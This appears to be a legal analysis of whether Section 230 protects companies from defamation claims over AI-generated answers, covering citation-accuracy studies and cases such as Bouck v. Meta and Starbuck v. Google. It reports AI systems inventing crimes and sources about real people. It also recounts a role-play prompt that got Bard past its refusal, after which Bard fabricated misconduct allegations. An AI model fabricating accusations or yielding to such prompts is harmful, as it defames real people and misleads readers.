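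If the link leads to the newspaper's accurate article about Baxter, the answer still has a real source and a working citation. But the newspaper never accused Alder, so the operator cannot name anyone else who did. The citation may even make things worse. Henderson and colleagues point out that a false statement can appear to come from an authoritative source when the system generated it. Researchers who tested such systems in 2023 found that many citations did not support the sentences beside them.

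Several real complaints follow this pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service, a man alleged in one of the first AI defamation suits that Microsoft's Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely told potential customers that the state attorney general had sued it. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) reports that the company also alleges that the sources Google cited did not contain the accusation.

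Sometimes the source supplies most of a statement but not the damaging part. Asked about cheating in chess, AI Overviews reportedly stated that the grandmaster Hans Niemann had admitted using a chess program against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player. Niemann had denied this and had filed a $100 million lawsuit against his accusers. Gray and Block think the answer probably came from his statements about online games he had played when much younger. He had made an admission, but the software attached it to a different opponent. Under the first of the courts' three steps, the defamatory part is the claim that the opponent was Carlsen, which Niemann did not provide.

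### Free generation

Henderson and colleagues describe a spectrum from a search engine to a "creative engine" and place most model-generated text near the creative end.

Some generated output is closer to a search result. If many websites had copied the blogger's accusation before the developer collected its training data, the model might reproduce it almost word for word. The operator could then argue that the blogger provided the accusation. The statute doesn't obviously treat a copy from a search index differently from one produced by a model's weights.

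To show that text came from a third party, a search company can give the court the page it copied. This would be harder for the operator of a freely generating model, who would have to find the original post in an enormous training collection and then persuade the court that the answer came from it. A single similar post would not prove much, because the model could have produced an accusation against Alder without it.

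If the training text contained only the newspaper's article about Baxter, the operator has almost no basis for claiming Section 230 protection. The model may have produced the accusation because articles about roofing firms often mention lawsuits, or because Alder and Baxter appeared in the same context. The operator might call this a remix of third-party material, but Baughman argues that this defence should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist in any form before the chatbot generated it.

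### The dispute over generated text

Lawyers began arguing about free generation soon after ChatGPT appeared, and much of the argument concerns the phrase "in whole or in part" in Section 230's definition of an information content provider.

People who oppose immunity often cite Justice Gorsuch's remark at the 2023 *Gonzalez v. Google* hearing that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond digesting content. The remark seems more tentative in the transcript, which Henderson and colleagues reproduce. Gorsuch began by restating a lawyer's argument that the neutral tools test fails because software can create content while following neutral rules. He said such content "is not protected", then added, "let's assume that's right", and turned to YouTube's recommendations. He relied on the statute's list of software functions and did not discuss the words "in part". The Court later decided the case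 without interpreting Section 230. The problem he raised is still serious, because a program can treat every question alike and still write a new sentence.

Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, argue that even a partial role in creating content rules out immunity, and that programs such as ChatGPT create content by definition. Reason reports that Cox told The Washington Post the same year that "Section 230 will not be a defense" if someone challenged ChatGPT's content as illegal. Their view carries some authority, but a court interprets the statute's text and need not follow what its sponsors say decades later. They also left out the material contribution test. Yelp keeps its immunity even though it creates its star ratings in an ordinary sense. ChatGPT's authorship matters legally only if it extends to the unlawful part of the answer. It clearly does for the invented accusation against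 Alder, but it may not for a recited copy of the blogger's post.

Perault relied on the same phrase. He argued that a model that drafts text at a user's request develops it at least in part, whereas Twitter does not draft tweets for its users. He thought that deleting "in part" from the definition would immunise language models when they produce illegal content in response to a prompt. If he is right, his argument depends mostly on those two words. He considered the deletion but found it too broad.

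Eugene Volokh, a law professor, reached a similar result by asking whom the victim could sue. He describes the output as "composed by the programs themselves", a phrase the Congressional Research Service quotes. Immunity ordinarily leaves a defamed person free to sue whoever wrote the accusation, but immunity for a chatbot's invention would, he wrote, "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person". Baughman also cites his answer to the remix argument, which is that people build their sentences from words and patterns they have heard before, and that does not excuse them when the result is defamatory.

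Treating the chatbot itself as the other information content provider might get around Volokh's point, but a program that a company owns and runs does not fit comfortably within the statutory definition, which covers "any person or entity". Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer whom Nolan interviewed, said that although the code determines what the user reads, it is still the platform's code.

The best-known case for immunity is Jess Miers's Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). Miers argued that ChatGPT only rearranges third-party material from its training data, much as Google's snippets do. Because ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, she also compared it with the blank "Additional Comments" box that the court protected in *Roommates.com*. But she thought immunity would probably not be available if OpenAI had hard-coded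 unlawful responses.

Her training-data argument has some support in rulings on autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a search as someone types. Like a language model, autocomplete predicts likely text. Two federal trial courts, one of them in *Obado*, protected search engines from claims about defamatory suggestions. They reasoned that a suggestion shows only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with the words in question. That reasoning works if other people made the connection. It might help an operator whose model repeats the blogger, because the blogger connected Alder with a lawsuit, but it doesn't fit the newspaper version, where nobody made that connection.

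Miers thought the strongest argument was that the user who enters the query is the original content provider. She preferred it to the remixing argument when a reader asked in the comments what would happen if a model reached a conclusion that appeared nowhere online. OpenAI has said something loosely similar outside the context of Section 230, describing the "content" of a ChatGPT exchange as both the user's input and the program's output.

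But the words "in part" allow for more than one provider. If the company helped to create an answer, it has no immunity, even if the user helped too. The comparison with the blank box also fails in the roofing example, because users of the housing site typed the offensive comments themselves, whereas the homeowner typed a question and received an accusation. Henderson and colleagues had a similar experience with Google's chatbot Bard. It declined to answer when they asked what Peter Henderson was accused of. When they began the prompt with "Be a great private investigator", it generated detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct, along with invented quotations from him, although the prompt contained no allegation.

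In December 2023, the Congressional Research Service took a middle position, expecting courts to look at how the particular product generates its output and which part of that output the plaintiff calls illegal. Results could therefore vary between products and between claims about the same product. It compared a model that assembles training data into new claims with Accusearch, which lost its immunity because it developed telephone records, but it also compared models with search engines, autocomplete and Facebook's algorithms in *Force*, all of which courts had protected. It noted that a court could skip the neutral tools test if it decided that the AI provider had created the output.

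This position fits the precedents better than a rule that covers all generative AI or none of it, and it gives fairly clear answers in some cases. If a model recites the blogger's post, it is open to dispute who provided the accusation. If the model invents an accusation against Alder, the material contribution test and the words "in part" both support treating the company as a provider of it. A court would have another reason to do so if the company trained the model on responses it paid people to write.

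The neutral tools argument has also weakened somewhat. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered advertising menus that let landlords exclude people in protected groups. Facebook had created the categories and assigned users to them, and the court treated it as a co-developer of the content. The court added that knowingly offering a discriminatory tool to housing advertisers is not neutral, even if other advertisers can use the tool too. Ryan sees the decision as a sign that courts may hold services responsible for more of what their software does. Most language models are less directly connected to any particular illegal act than a menu for excluding tenants is, so the case helps plaintiffs only a little.

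Miers has since changed her mind. By early 2026 she was telling Reason that chatbots are tightly controlled systems that express their developers' editorial framing and do more than remix third-party content. In her view, this makes providers at least partial creators of the output, so Section 230 does not protect them. She would still hesitate to hold a company liable when a user deliberately gets around its reasonable safeguards.

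Wyden has kept to his original view, telling Gizmodo in January 2026 that the law does not protect chatbots for content they generate (*Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*). However, the scholar Shaheen, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026), finds statutory support for a broad immunity but considers it harmful. In August 2026, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still treated it as an open question whether Section 230 covers generative AI that analyses users' content without altering it.

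### When the user supplies the text

Miers's argument about prompts is strongest when the user types the unlawful words. Suppose a rival of Alder pastes the blogger's accusation into a chatbot and asks for it back as a bulleted list, and the model returns the same claim in that format. Henderson and colleagues thought that a system that reuses text from the prompt behaves more like a platform that copies what its users provide, and that the amount of copying could affect the Section 230 analysis. They had in mind prompts that give the model several examples to imitate.

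The operator's position weakens as the model adds more. If the rival supplies the lawsuit claim and asks for a more damaging version, and the model adds a bankruptcy, a court that follows *Roommates.com* would treat the two claims separately. The rival asked for something worse, but the operator's software supplied the false claim of bankruptcy.

A private exchange like this might not lead to a defamation case, because a statement is defamatory only if it reaches someone other than the person it concerns. Only the rival reads the answer, and the rival already knew about the accusation. The question matters more when a chatbot posts its replies publicly, as Grok does on the social network X.

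In January 2026, after users prompted Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, X's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk was treating the user as the source. The user chose the victim and requested the image, but Grok produced it. If both contributed to what made the image unlawful, the user's responsibility does not remove the company's. Wyden said companies should be fully responsible for such results.

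Ryan lists jailbreaks, prompts that users design to defeat a model's safeguards, among the factors courts may consider. A jailbreak shows that the company tried to prevent the output, which matters if the question is whether the company encouraged it. But it does not by itself show that the user wrote the output. A user who tricks a chatbot into inventing a crime by Alder bears much of the blame, but the details of the crime may still come from the model.

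### Companies that host other companies' models

Many services run models they did not develop. Henderson and colleagues mention HuggingFace Chat, which in 2023 offered only third-party models. They thought the host probably had Section 230 immunity, but the model's creator might not. On this view, the creator is the other information content provider that the third condition requires.

Mark Lemley, one of the co-authors, told GZERO's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology, although that company may have a claim against the one that designed or trained the model. He said much also depends on any fine-tuning the deploying company does. This is compatible with the earlier statement about hosting if hosting means offering a model unchanged. A home-repair website that trains a model further on its own material and presents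 the answers as its own advice has done more than host it.

Even when a host changes nothing, it can be unclear who created a particular answer. The developer trained the model but may never have seen the homeowner's question, and the host's computers generated the reply. If each company could successfully blame the other, Alder would have nobody to sue, which is the result Volokh warned about. Courts could avoid that result by relying on the words "in part" to find that both companies helped create the answer.

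The law is clearer when a social network hosts something a user made with AI elsewhere. Suppose the homeowner copies a chatbot's false answer about Alder into a post. The network did not write the answer or choose to publish it, so it looks like any other host of a user's post. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee argued that Section 230 may still protect the hosting of AI-made posts but should not protect an AI provider from liability for harm its own system's outputs cause.

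A social network that runs its own chatbot can both host users' content and generate its own. An article in Lawfare distinguishes between AI-made posts that users upload to X and Grok's answers when users ask it to verify those posts. If the homeowner posts the false claim about Alder and Grok replies that it is true, X could claim immunity for her post but would have much more trouble claiming it for Grok's reply.

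## How closely AI answers follow the sources they cite

When an AI answer cites a page that does not support it, the company cannot identify another provider of the information. Measurements of how often links support the sentences that cite them therefore give a rough idea of how often a company would have any basis for arguing that someone else provided the information.

Researchers usually check whether a citation is right, whereas a court would ask who supplied the harmful part of the statement. An AI system may link to the wrong page when repeating something another website published, or repeat a lie from a page it cites correctly.

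### How a sourced answer goes wrong

Alder Roofing, the invented firm that nobody has sued, can illustrate six common failures.

| Failure | Example | Who supplied the harmful part? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong document fetched | The state sued another firm called Alder Roofing, a thousand miles away. The answer applies the lawsuit to the local one. | Nobody outside the company |
| Two entities merged | An article reports a lawsuit against Baxter and mentions Alder as a competitor. The answer has the state suing Alder. | Nobody outside the company |
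| Qualification dropped | A newspaper reports that the state investigated Alder and cleared it. The answer mentions only the investigation. | The newspaper in part, but it also reported the outcome |
| Claim added | A newspaper reports complaints about delays. The answer adds that Alder kept customers' deposits. | Nobody outside the company |
| Citation attached to the wrong sentence | The answer repeats a blogger's false accusation but links it to Alder's own website. | The blogger, although the link leads elsewhere |
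| False source repeated faithfully | The answer repeats the blogger's accusation and links to the blog. | The blogger |

Errors in the search step can be hard to detect afterwards. If the software fetches a page about a different company called Alder Roofing, the model may summarise that page accurately, and a checker that compares the summary with the page will find nothing wrong.

Google's AI Overviews have also departed from their cited sources in other ways. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found one that gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but the cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, describe a parent's question about whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

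A system can follow a false source perfectly and still mislead people. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A test of whether citations support an answer would count a faithful summary of such a story as a success.

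Some AI answers cite sources that do not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes these citations from those to real sources that do not support the claim, and notes that the usual benchmarks test only for the second kind.

### The 2023 audit

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) carried out an early audit of this kind in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 questions to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. They collected the answers in February and March 2023, and 34 trained annotators compared them with the cited pages.

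The audit measured citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of sentences about the outside world that their own citations fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose an answer has three sentences. Two links each fully support the first sentence, an irrelevant link follows the second, and the third has no link. Recall is then one in three, and precision is two in three.

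On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Only 11.1% of YouChat's sentences were fully supported, compared with 58.7% to 68.7% for the other three services. Bing Chat had the highest share of citations that supported their sentence, at 89.5%.

Liu and colleagues counted a sentence without a link as unsupported even if a page elsewhere on the web confirmed it, so these results do not mean that the models invented half of what they wrote. They also stress that they measured whether readers could check a statement, not whether it was true. But some of the errors would matter in court. One answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured "the first direct image of an exoplanet" and linked to a NASA page, but the page reported that Webb had confirmed *its* first exoplanet. An equally small change to an article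 about a person could create an accusation.

The annotators rarely seemed put off. They gave the answers an average of 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine configurations of public AI services with 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. Some configurations were search engines that write a short answer, and others were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The study used GPT-5 to judge whether any source listed in an answer supported each relevant statement.

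For two of the search engines, You.com and Perplexity, between 23% and 47% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The deep research agents varied much more, from 12.5% unsupported for GPT-5's version to 97.5% for Perplexity's. The 97.5% figure seems inconsistent with the finding that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, unless most of the accurate citations followed sentences the judge had marked irrelevant. GPT-5's verdicts on support agreed only moderately with human annotators' (a correlation of 0.62).

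Results were better on a separate benchmark of 100 difficult research tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports citation accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The benchmark assumes that the cited pages can be opened.

Three teams have studied Google's AI Overviews. Google has said that these summaries "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model works from retrieved pages. Xu and colleagues tested this with 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. They used an AI model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of every page its overview cited.

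The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of them, and at least one page contradicted 2.7%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. In the remaining 1.4%, the sources disagreed with one another. Xu and colleagues count these disputed claims as failures too, but a company sued over one might still be able to name the source that made it. Overall, 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

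The 11% failure rate may be too high. The researchers could not read pages on social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the software checked them. On the other hand, the researchers counted loosely supported claims as supported, including the Oscars end time taken from the wrong year. A court might not count a similar mistake about a criminal charge as supported.

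Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews it could assess contained the right answer, but the cited sources supported only 67% of the individual claims. Of the overviews, 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and it acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

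In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They used HallOumi, a classifier made by Oumi, to compare each cited statement in the resulting overviews with the pages cited for it. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. Because the classifier was stricter than human coders, the researchers estimated a corrected figure of 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

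The studies' main results cannot be ranked against one another, because they define support differently.

| Study | Questions | Text used for the check | Sentences with no citation | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Searches, forum posts and essay topics | Pages cited in the sentence | Count as failures | 51.5% of sentences |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Debates and expert questions | Every source listed in the answer | Pass if any listed source supports them | 2.5% to 87.5% of relevant statements |
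| Oumi | Short factual questions | Passages that the links point to | Checked like the others | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all cited pages | Checked like the others | 89.0% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, many of them long | Pages cited for the statement | Left out | 47.1% of statements, or 56.7% corrected |

Results for health answers vary widely with the method used. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in 74 health overviews, the highest rate of any category they studied. Agnoli and colleagues found support for about half, using longer questions, a different checker and a narrower choice of text. If they had also counted uncited factual claims as failures, as Liu and colleagues did, their uncorrected figure of 47.1% would have dropped to about 33%.

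For the same reason, the 2023 and 2026 figures don't show whether AI search now follows its sources more closely. But Oumi ran its test twice, before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder.

An AI system that answers correctly but cites poorly may not be relying on the pages it cites. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported an overview and how well it met the physicians' criteria. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. They suggest, among other explanations, that the system may write an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does. Liu told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that it was unclear how often such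 models rely on what they retrieve and how often they generate content themselves. If a system does add its citations afterwards, a matching page shows that someone else published the same information, but not that the answer came from that page.

None of these studies counted defamatory statements. Most unsupported claims harm nobody. An example is one overview's claim that the ticket site AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival. The chance of a valid lawsuit is therefore far lower than the 11% failure rate. At Google's scale, though, even a very small share of damaging errors could affect many people.

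### Techniques that tie answers to their sources

Developers can keep answers close to their sources by copying passages by position, checking quotations against the original text, testing whether a source supports each sentence, or having the system decline to answer. The first two methods let a company prove that someone else wrote the quoted words, while the other two only make unsupported statements less common.

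To copy by position, the software stores each page as a string of characters. A model selects where a passage starts and ends, such as characters 2,140 to 2,310, and an ordinary program copies the text between them exactly. Because the model never writes the words, it cannot change a name or add a crime. A record of the page and positions lets the company prove where the passage came from. But the model can still select the wrong page, or end the passage just before the sentence that clears Alder.

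Copying also tends to make answers less useful. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports a human evaluation of seven systems, ranging from lists of copied snippets to freely written answers. The questions covered web searches, requests for simpler language, multi-step reasoning problems and medical advice. As systems moved from copying towards free writing, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50% and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. Google's Gemini, one of the seven systems, scored well on usefulness but properly cited only 15.0% of its sentences.

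Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023. Of the four services they tested, Bing Chat wrote sentences that most closely resembled their sources and had the most accurate citations, but annotators rated its answers the least useful. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Citation precision and usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 across the four services, but that is too few services to establish a general rule.

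A system can produce a more readable answer by letting a model write around quotations and then checking the quotations. Worledge and colleagues gave GPT-4 relevant passages of about 1,000 characters each and told it to answer in word-for-word quotations. A program then searched the passages for the exact sequence of characters in each quotation, a method called string matching. If the model had changed "investigated" to "sued" in a quotation, the search would have found no match. A company can delete any quotation that fails this test.

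The researchers generated each answer ten times and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words, which takes more computation. Even then, only 82% of the words were inside quotations, which averaged 14.5 words each. The model wrote the other 18%, and a few joining words are enough to connect Alder to a lawsuit against Baxter. Worledge and colleagues also require that a good quotation not misrepresent its original context. String matching cannot test this, so a reader still has to open the page to check.

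Paraphrases need a different test because their wording differs from the source's. Developers can check whether the source entails the sentence, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the sentence. Worledge and colleagues distinguish strict paraphrases, which convey the same information as the source, from "entailed" sentences, which may leave information out but may not add any. With a strict paraphrase, the sentence also entails the source.

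The looser standard catches an invented claim about deposits but can miss a dropped qualification. "The state investigated Alder and cleared it" entails "The state investigated Alder", although the shorter sentence is more damaging. A company worried about defamation would also need to test whether the summary entails the source, and many useful summaries would fail because they leave out part of the source.

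The tests also make mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements. The coders judged 67 of them supported. HallOumi accepted 54, including three that the coders rejected. If Google had deleted every statement that HallOumi rejected, the unsupported share of this small sample would have fallen from 33% to about 6%, but 16 of the 67 supported statements would also have been lost. Those deletions could include a qualification needed to make the remaining statements fair.

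Xu and colleagues used a more accurate checker, which agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 verdicts and was too lenient on the other two. Lenient errors are more dangerous for a company that uses a checker as a filter, because they let unsupported claims through.

Developers can also reduce errors before the model writes anything. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes a small research agent that runs on a personal device. When the agent's model received more text from each source, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. The share was also 58% when the researchers supplied the correct sources, so better searching alone would not have fixed the remaining unsupported claims.

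Finally, a system can decline to answer when it finds no supporting source. This prevents errors only if it declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. In the 2023 audit, NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of the questions, while perplexity.ai answered almost all of them, yet the two had nearly the same recall and precision. NeevaAI showed its answers on an ordinary search results page, so users still had the search results when it gave no answer.

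Google says it shows AI Overviews only when it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Xu and colleagues saw them for 13.7% of trending searches and 7.5% of searches about politics. But across 19 topics, the researchers found no clear relationship between how often overviews appeared and how well their sources supported them.

Google was much less selective with the health questions, showing overviews for 96.4% of them. About 9% of those overviews cited no source, and the share was 17.6% for the riskiest questions, such as possible emergencies. A rule against answering without a source would have blocked the unsourced overviews, and a rule against any uncited factual statement would have removed about a fifth of all the statements in the text. Neither rule would have stopped the advice to keep the child awake, because it had a citation.

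## What courts have ruled on AI-generated content

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court for northern California ruled in two lawsuits over scam advertisements on Facebook. Both concerned "pump-and-dump" schemes involving penny stocks of Chinese companies, in which criminals talk people into buying a stock and then sell their own shares at the higher price. Meta, which owns Facebook, relied on Section 230 in both cases. It lost in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that its software had helped to write the advertisements, but won in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged only that its software had spread them.

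### Writing an advertisement and spreading it

The software in *Bouck* was Advantage+ Creative, a generative AI tool that combines an advertiser's message with new text, images and video to produce a series of advertisements. Seeborg gave the example of someone who wants to promise astronomical weekly returns. He wrote that the tool would not have come up with the resulting language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta" (quoted on Eric Goldman's blog).

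The advertisements were unlawful because they contained false statements that led users to click on them. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of these statements, which would make Meta a content provider alongside the scammers. Meta cited *Carafano*, the case about the fake dating profile, but Seeborg distinguished it because Meta had allegedly written some of the false statements itself.

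Seeborg also relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, an earlier case in the same court. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, had sued over scam advertisements that used his image. As Seeborg described it, the court in *Forrest* accepted that optimising an advertisement's appearance to drive engagement contributed enough to its illegality to defeat immunity. This stretches the material contribution test, because improving the layout can make a lie more effective without making it more false. The *Bouck* plaintiffs had a stronger argument, since they alleged that Meta had generated words and pictures as well as adjusting the advertisements' appearance.

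In *Suddeth*, scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in advertisements to fake endorsements of certain investments. The plaintiffs blamed Meta's algorithms for amplifying the advertisements, an allegation Seeborg called "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". The scammers alone had chosen whose likeness to use and what endorsement to invent. Meta's tools may have helped the fraud succeed, but they were content-neutral. Seeborg followed two Ninth Circuit decisions, *Dyroff* and *Grindr*, and explained that the *Bouck* plaintiffs had alleged a much larger role for Meta.

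The two cases come close to a controlled comparison because they share a judge, a defendant, a date and a similar fraud, but the plaintiffs complained of different harms. The *Bouck* plaintiffs were investors who had believed false promises, and a tool that rewrites promises can easily add to that harm. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs objected to the use of their identities, and a tool that only improved the sales pitch would not have chosen whose identities to use. Seeborg also had to rule on what each complaint alleged, so he did not investigate whether Meta's AI had worked on the *Suddeth* advertisements too.

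*Bouck* leaves it unclear whether companies keep their immunity when their systems paraphrase. On a narrow reading, Meta lost because its tool allegedly added false statements of its own. On a broad reading, new wording is enough to make a company a content provider, even if a user supplied the underlying lie. Seeborg's opinion supports both readings. He referred to false statements that Meta had generated, but he also described language inspired by the scammers as Meta's creation. An AI search engine that faithfully restated a blogger's lie might keep its immunity on the narrow reading and lose it on the broad one.

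Goldman suggests that *Bouck* may mean Section 230 applies only in a limited way to generative AI. On his reading, it protects material that a model copies verbatim from its index or from a user, but not new output. Henderson and colleagues predicted something similar in 2023. Meta's tool was not a quotation system, however, so the ruling directly supports only their prediction about new text. The protection for quotation still rests mainly on older cases such as *O'Kroley*.

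The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that *Bouck* was a ruling on a motion to dismiss. Seeborg assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether Meta's tool had written any false advertisement. His decision does not bind other judges, and the Ninth Circuit may never review it.

Meta won the case less than three months later. It argued that if it had helped to create the advertisements, the suit was about false statements that had led people to buy securities. A 1998 federal law, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, blocks certain class actions of that kind under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on 11 June 2026. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta's statements helped the fraud but were not material to their decision to buy the stock, and he held that they could not claim both.

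The argument that overcame Section 230 therefore brought the plaintiffs' claims under a different bar. In theory they could sue under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts that they will because such claims are hard to plead. On 17 July another judge of the same court followed Seeborg in two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*. The 1998 law concerns investments, so it would not bar a claim by someone defamed by a chatbot. Seeborg also did not withdraw his reasoning about who wrote the advertisements when he dismissed the claims.

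### Google's defence in Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and political activist in Tennessee, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly generated about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. The outputs he lists included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that an ex-wife and other women had accused him of stalking, that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says that the ex-wife does not exist and that the outputs also included invented sources for the claims. Google did not argue that any of the statements was true.

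On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had raised three arguments: that Starbuck had not shown publication to anyone else, alleged facts showing actual malice, or properly alleged damages. For the purposes of its motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory. The opinion does not mention Section 230.

Delaware sets an unusually low standard at this stage. Its courts ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, whereas federal courts require a plausible claim. This made a large difference to the argument over publication, because one of Starbuck's main allegations rested on output from Google's own AI stating that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output while calling the others fabrications. Adams replied that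 it was at least possible that the software tracked such information and had reported it correctly.

The figure may turn out to be worthless as evidence, because a language model can invent numbers about itself, just as it can invent crimes. Google's records should be better evidence of what users saw. Starbuck also said that two people had approached him about the accusations, and Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them yet.

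The dispute over actual malice was about what people at Google knew. As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove that those responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and that she had resigned. Google's legal department received two further letters in July and August 2025, before the first of the 22 outputs.

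Google argued that Starbuck had not described what the letters said or shown that they reached the people responsible for the AI. Judge Adams thought that the legal department might be among those people, because building and managing such a product is a team effort. He also declined to disregard an output describing a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives disliked. Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence to win, but Adams held that he did not need it to begin discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

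Seeborg had faced a similar problem in *Bouck*, where Meta said that software, not a person, had reviewed the scam advertisements. He called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim ignorance. Goldman thought the judge had not seriously examined when a company knows what its machines have processed. Courts will have to answer that question more often if they treat companies as authors of AI output.

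Google also relied on warnings that its AI can make mistakes. It cited *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won in 2025, but Adams noted that the *Walters* court had evidence of what the user had seen. No such evidence was available yet in *Starbuck*. On damages, Adams found that Starbuck's account of emotional distress, including fears for his family's safety and a history of death threats, was sufficient under either Delaware or Tennessee law.

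Google may have left out Section 230 because the defence fit the alleged facts poorly. If the ex-wife and the sources are invented, the company would struggle to name anyone else who provided the accusations. It may also have wanted to avoid an unfavourable precedent. Omitting a defence from an early motion does not ordinarily waive it, so Google might still raise it. Eugene Volokh discussed the case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) and explained why he thinks Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, but Adams did not have to decide the question.

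### AI Overviews that cite real pages

Wolf River Electric's suit against Google is a better test of a grounded answer, because the AI Overviews at issue linked to real pages. In September 2024, employees of the Minnesota solar company found an overview stating that, "according to recent news reports", the state attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. According to Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the attorney general had never sued the company.

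The overview cited four pages, and the company goes through them in turn:

| Cited page | Wolf River's account of it |
|---|---|
| *Minnesota Star Tribune* article on hidden fees for home solar panels | Reports no attorney general's lawsuit against Wolf River |
| Customer review on Angie's List | Mentions no lawsuit and is not a news report |
| Attorney general's publication, April 2022 | Lists ten other parties and never mentions Wolf River |
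| KROC News report on the 2022 lawsuit | Names other companies and never mentions Wolf River |

Wolf River Electric does not deny that the newspaper article discussed it. If it did, Google's model may have combined the article with reports of a lawsuit against other solar companies, the same mistake as in the invented example of Alder and Baxter Roofing.

The details also changed from one search to the next. One overview dated the lawsuit to 2022 and described it as ongoing. Another dated it to March 2024 and listed Wolf River among several solar lenders, although the company does not lend money and the real lawsuit named four other firms. A third mentioned court-approved settlements that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. These differences would make it harder for Google to argue that it was passing on a single accusation made by someone else.

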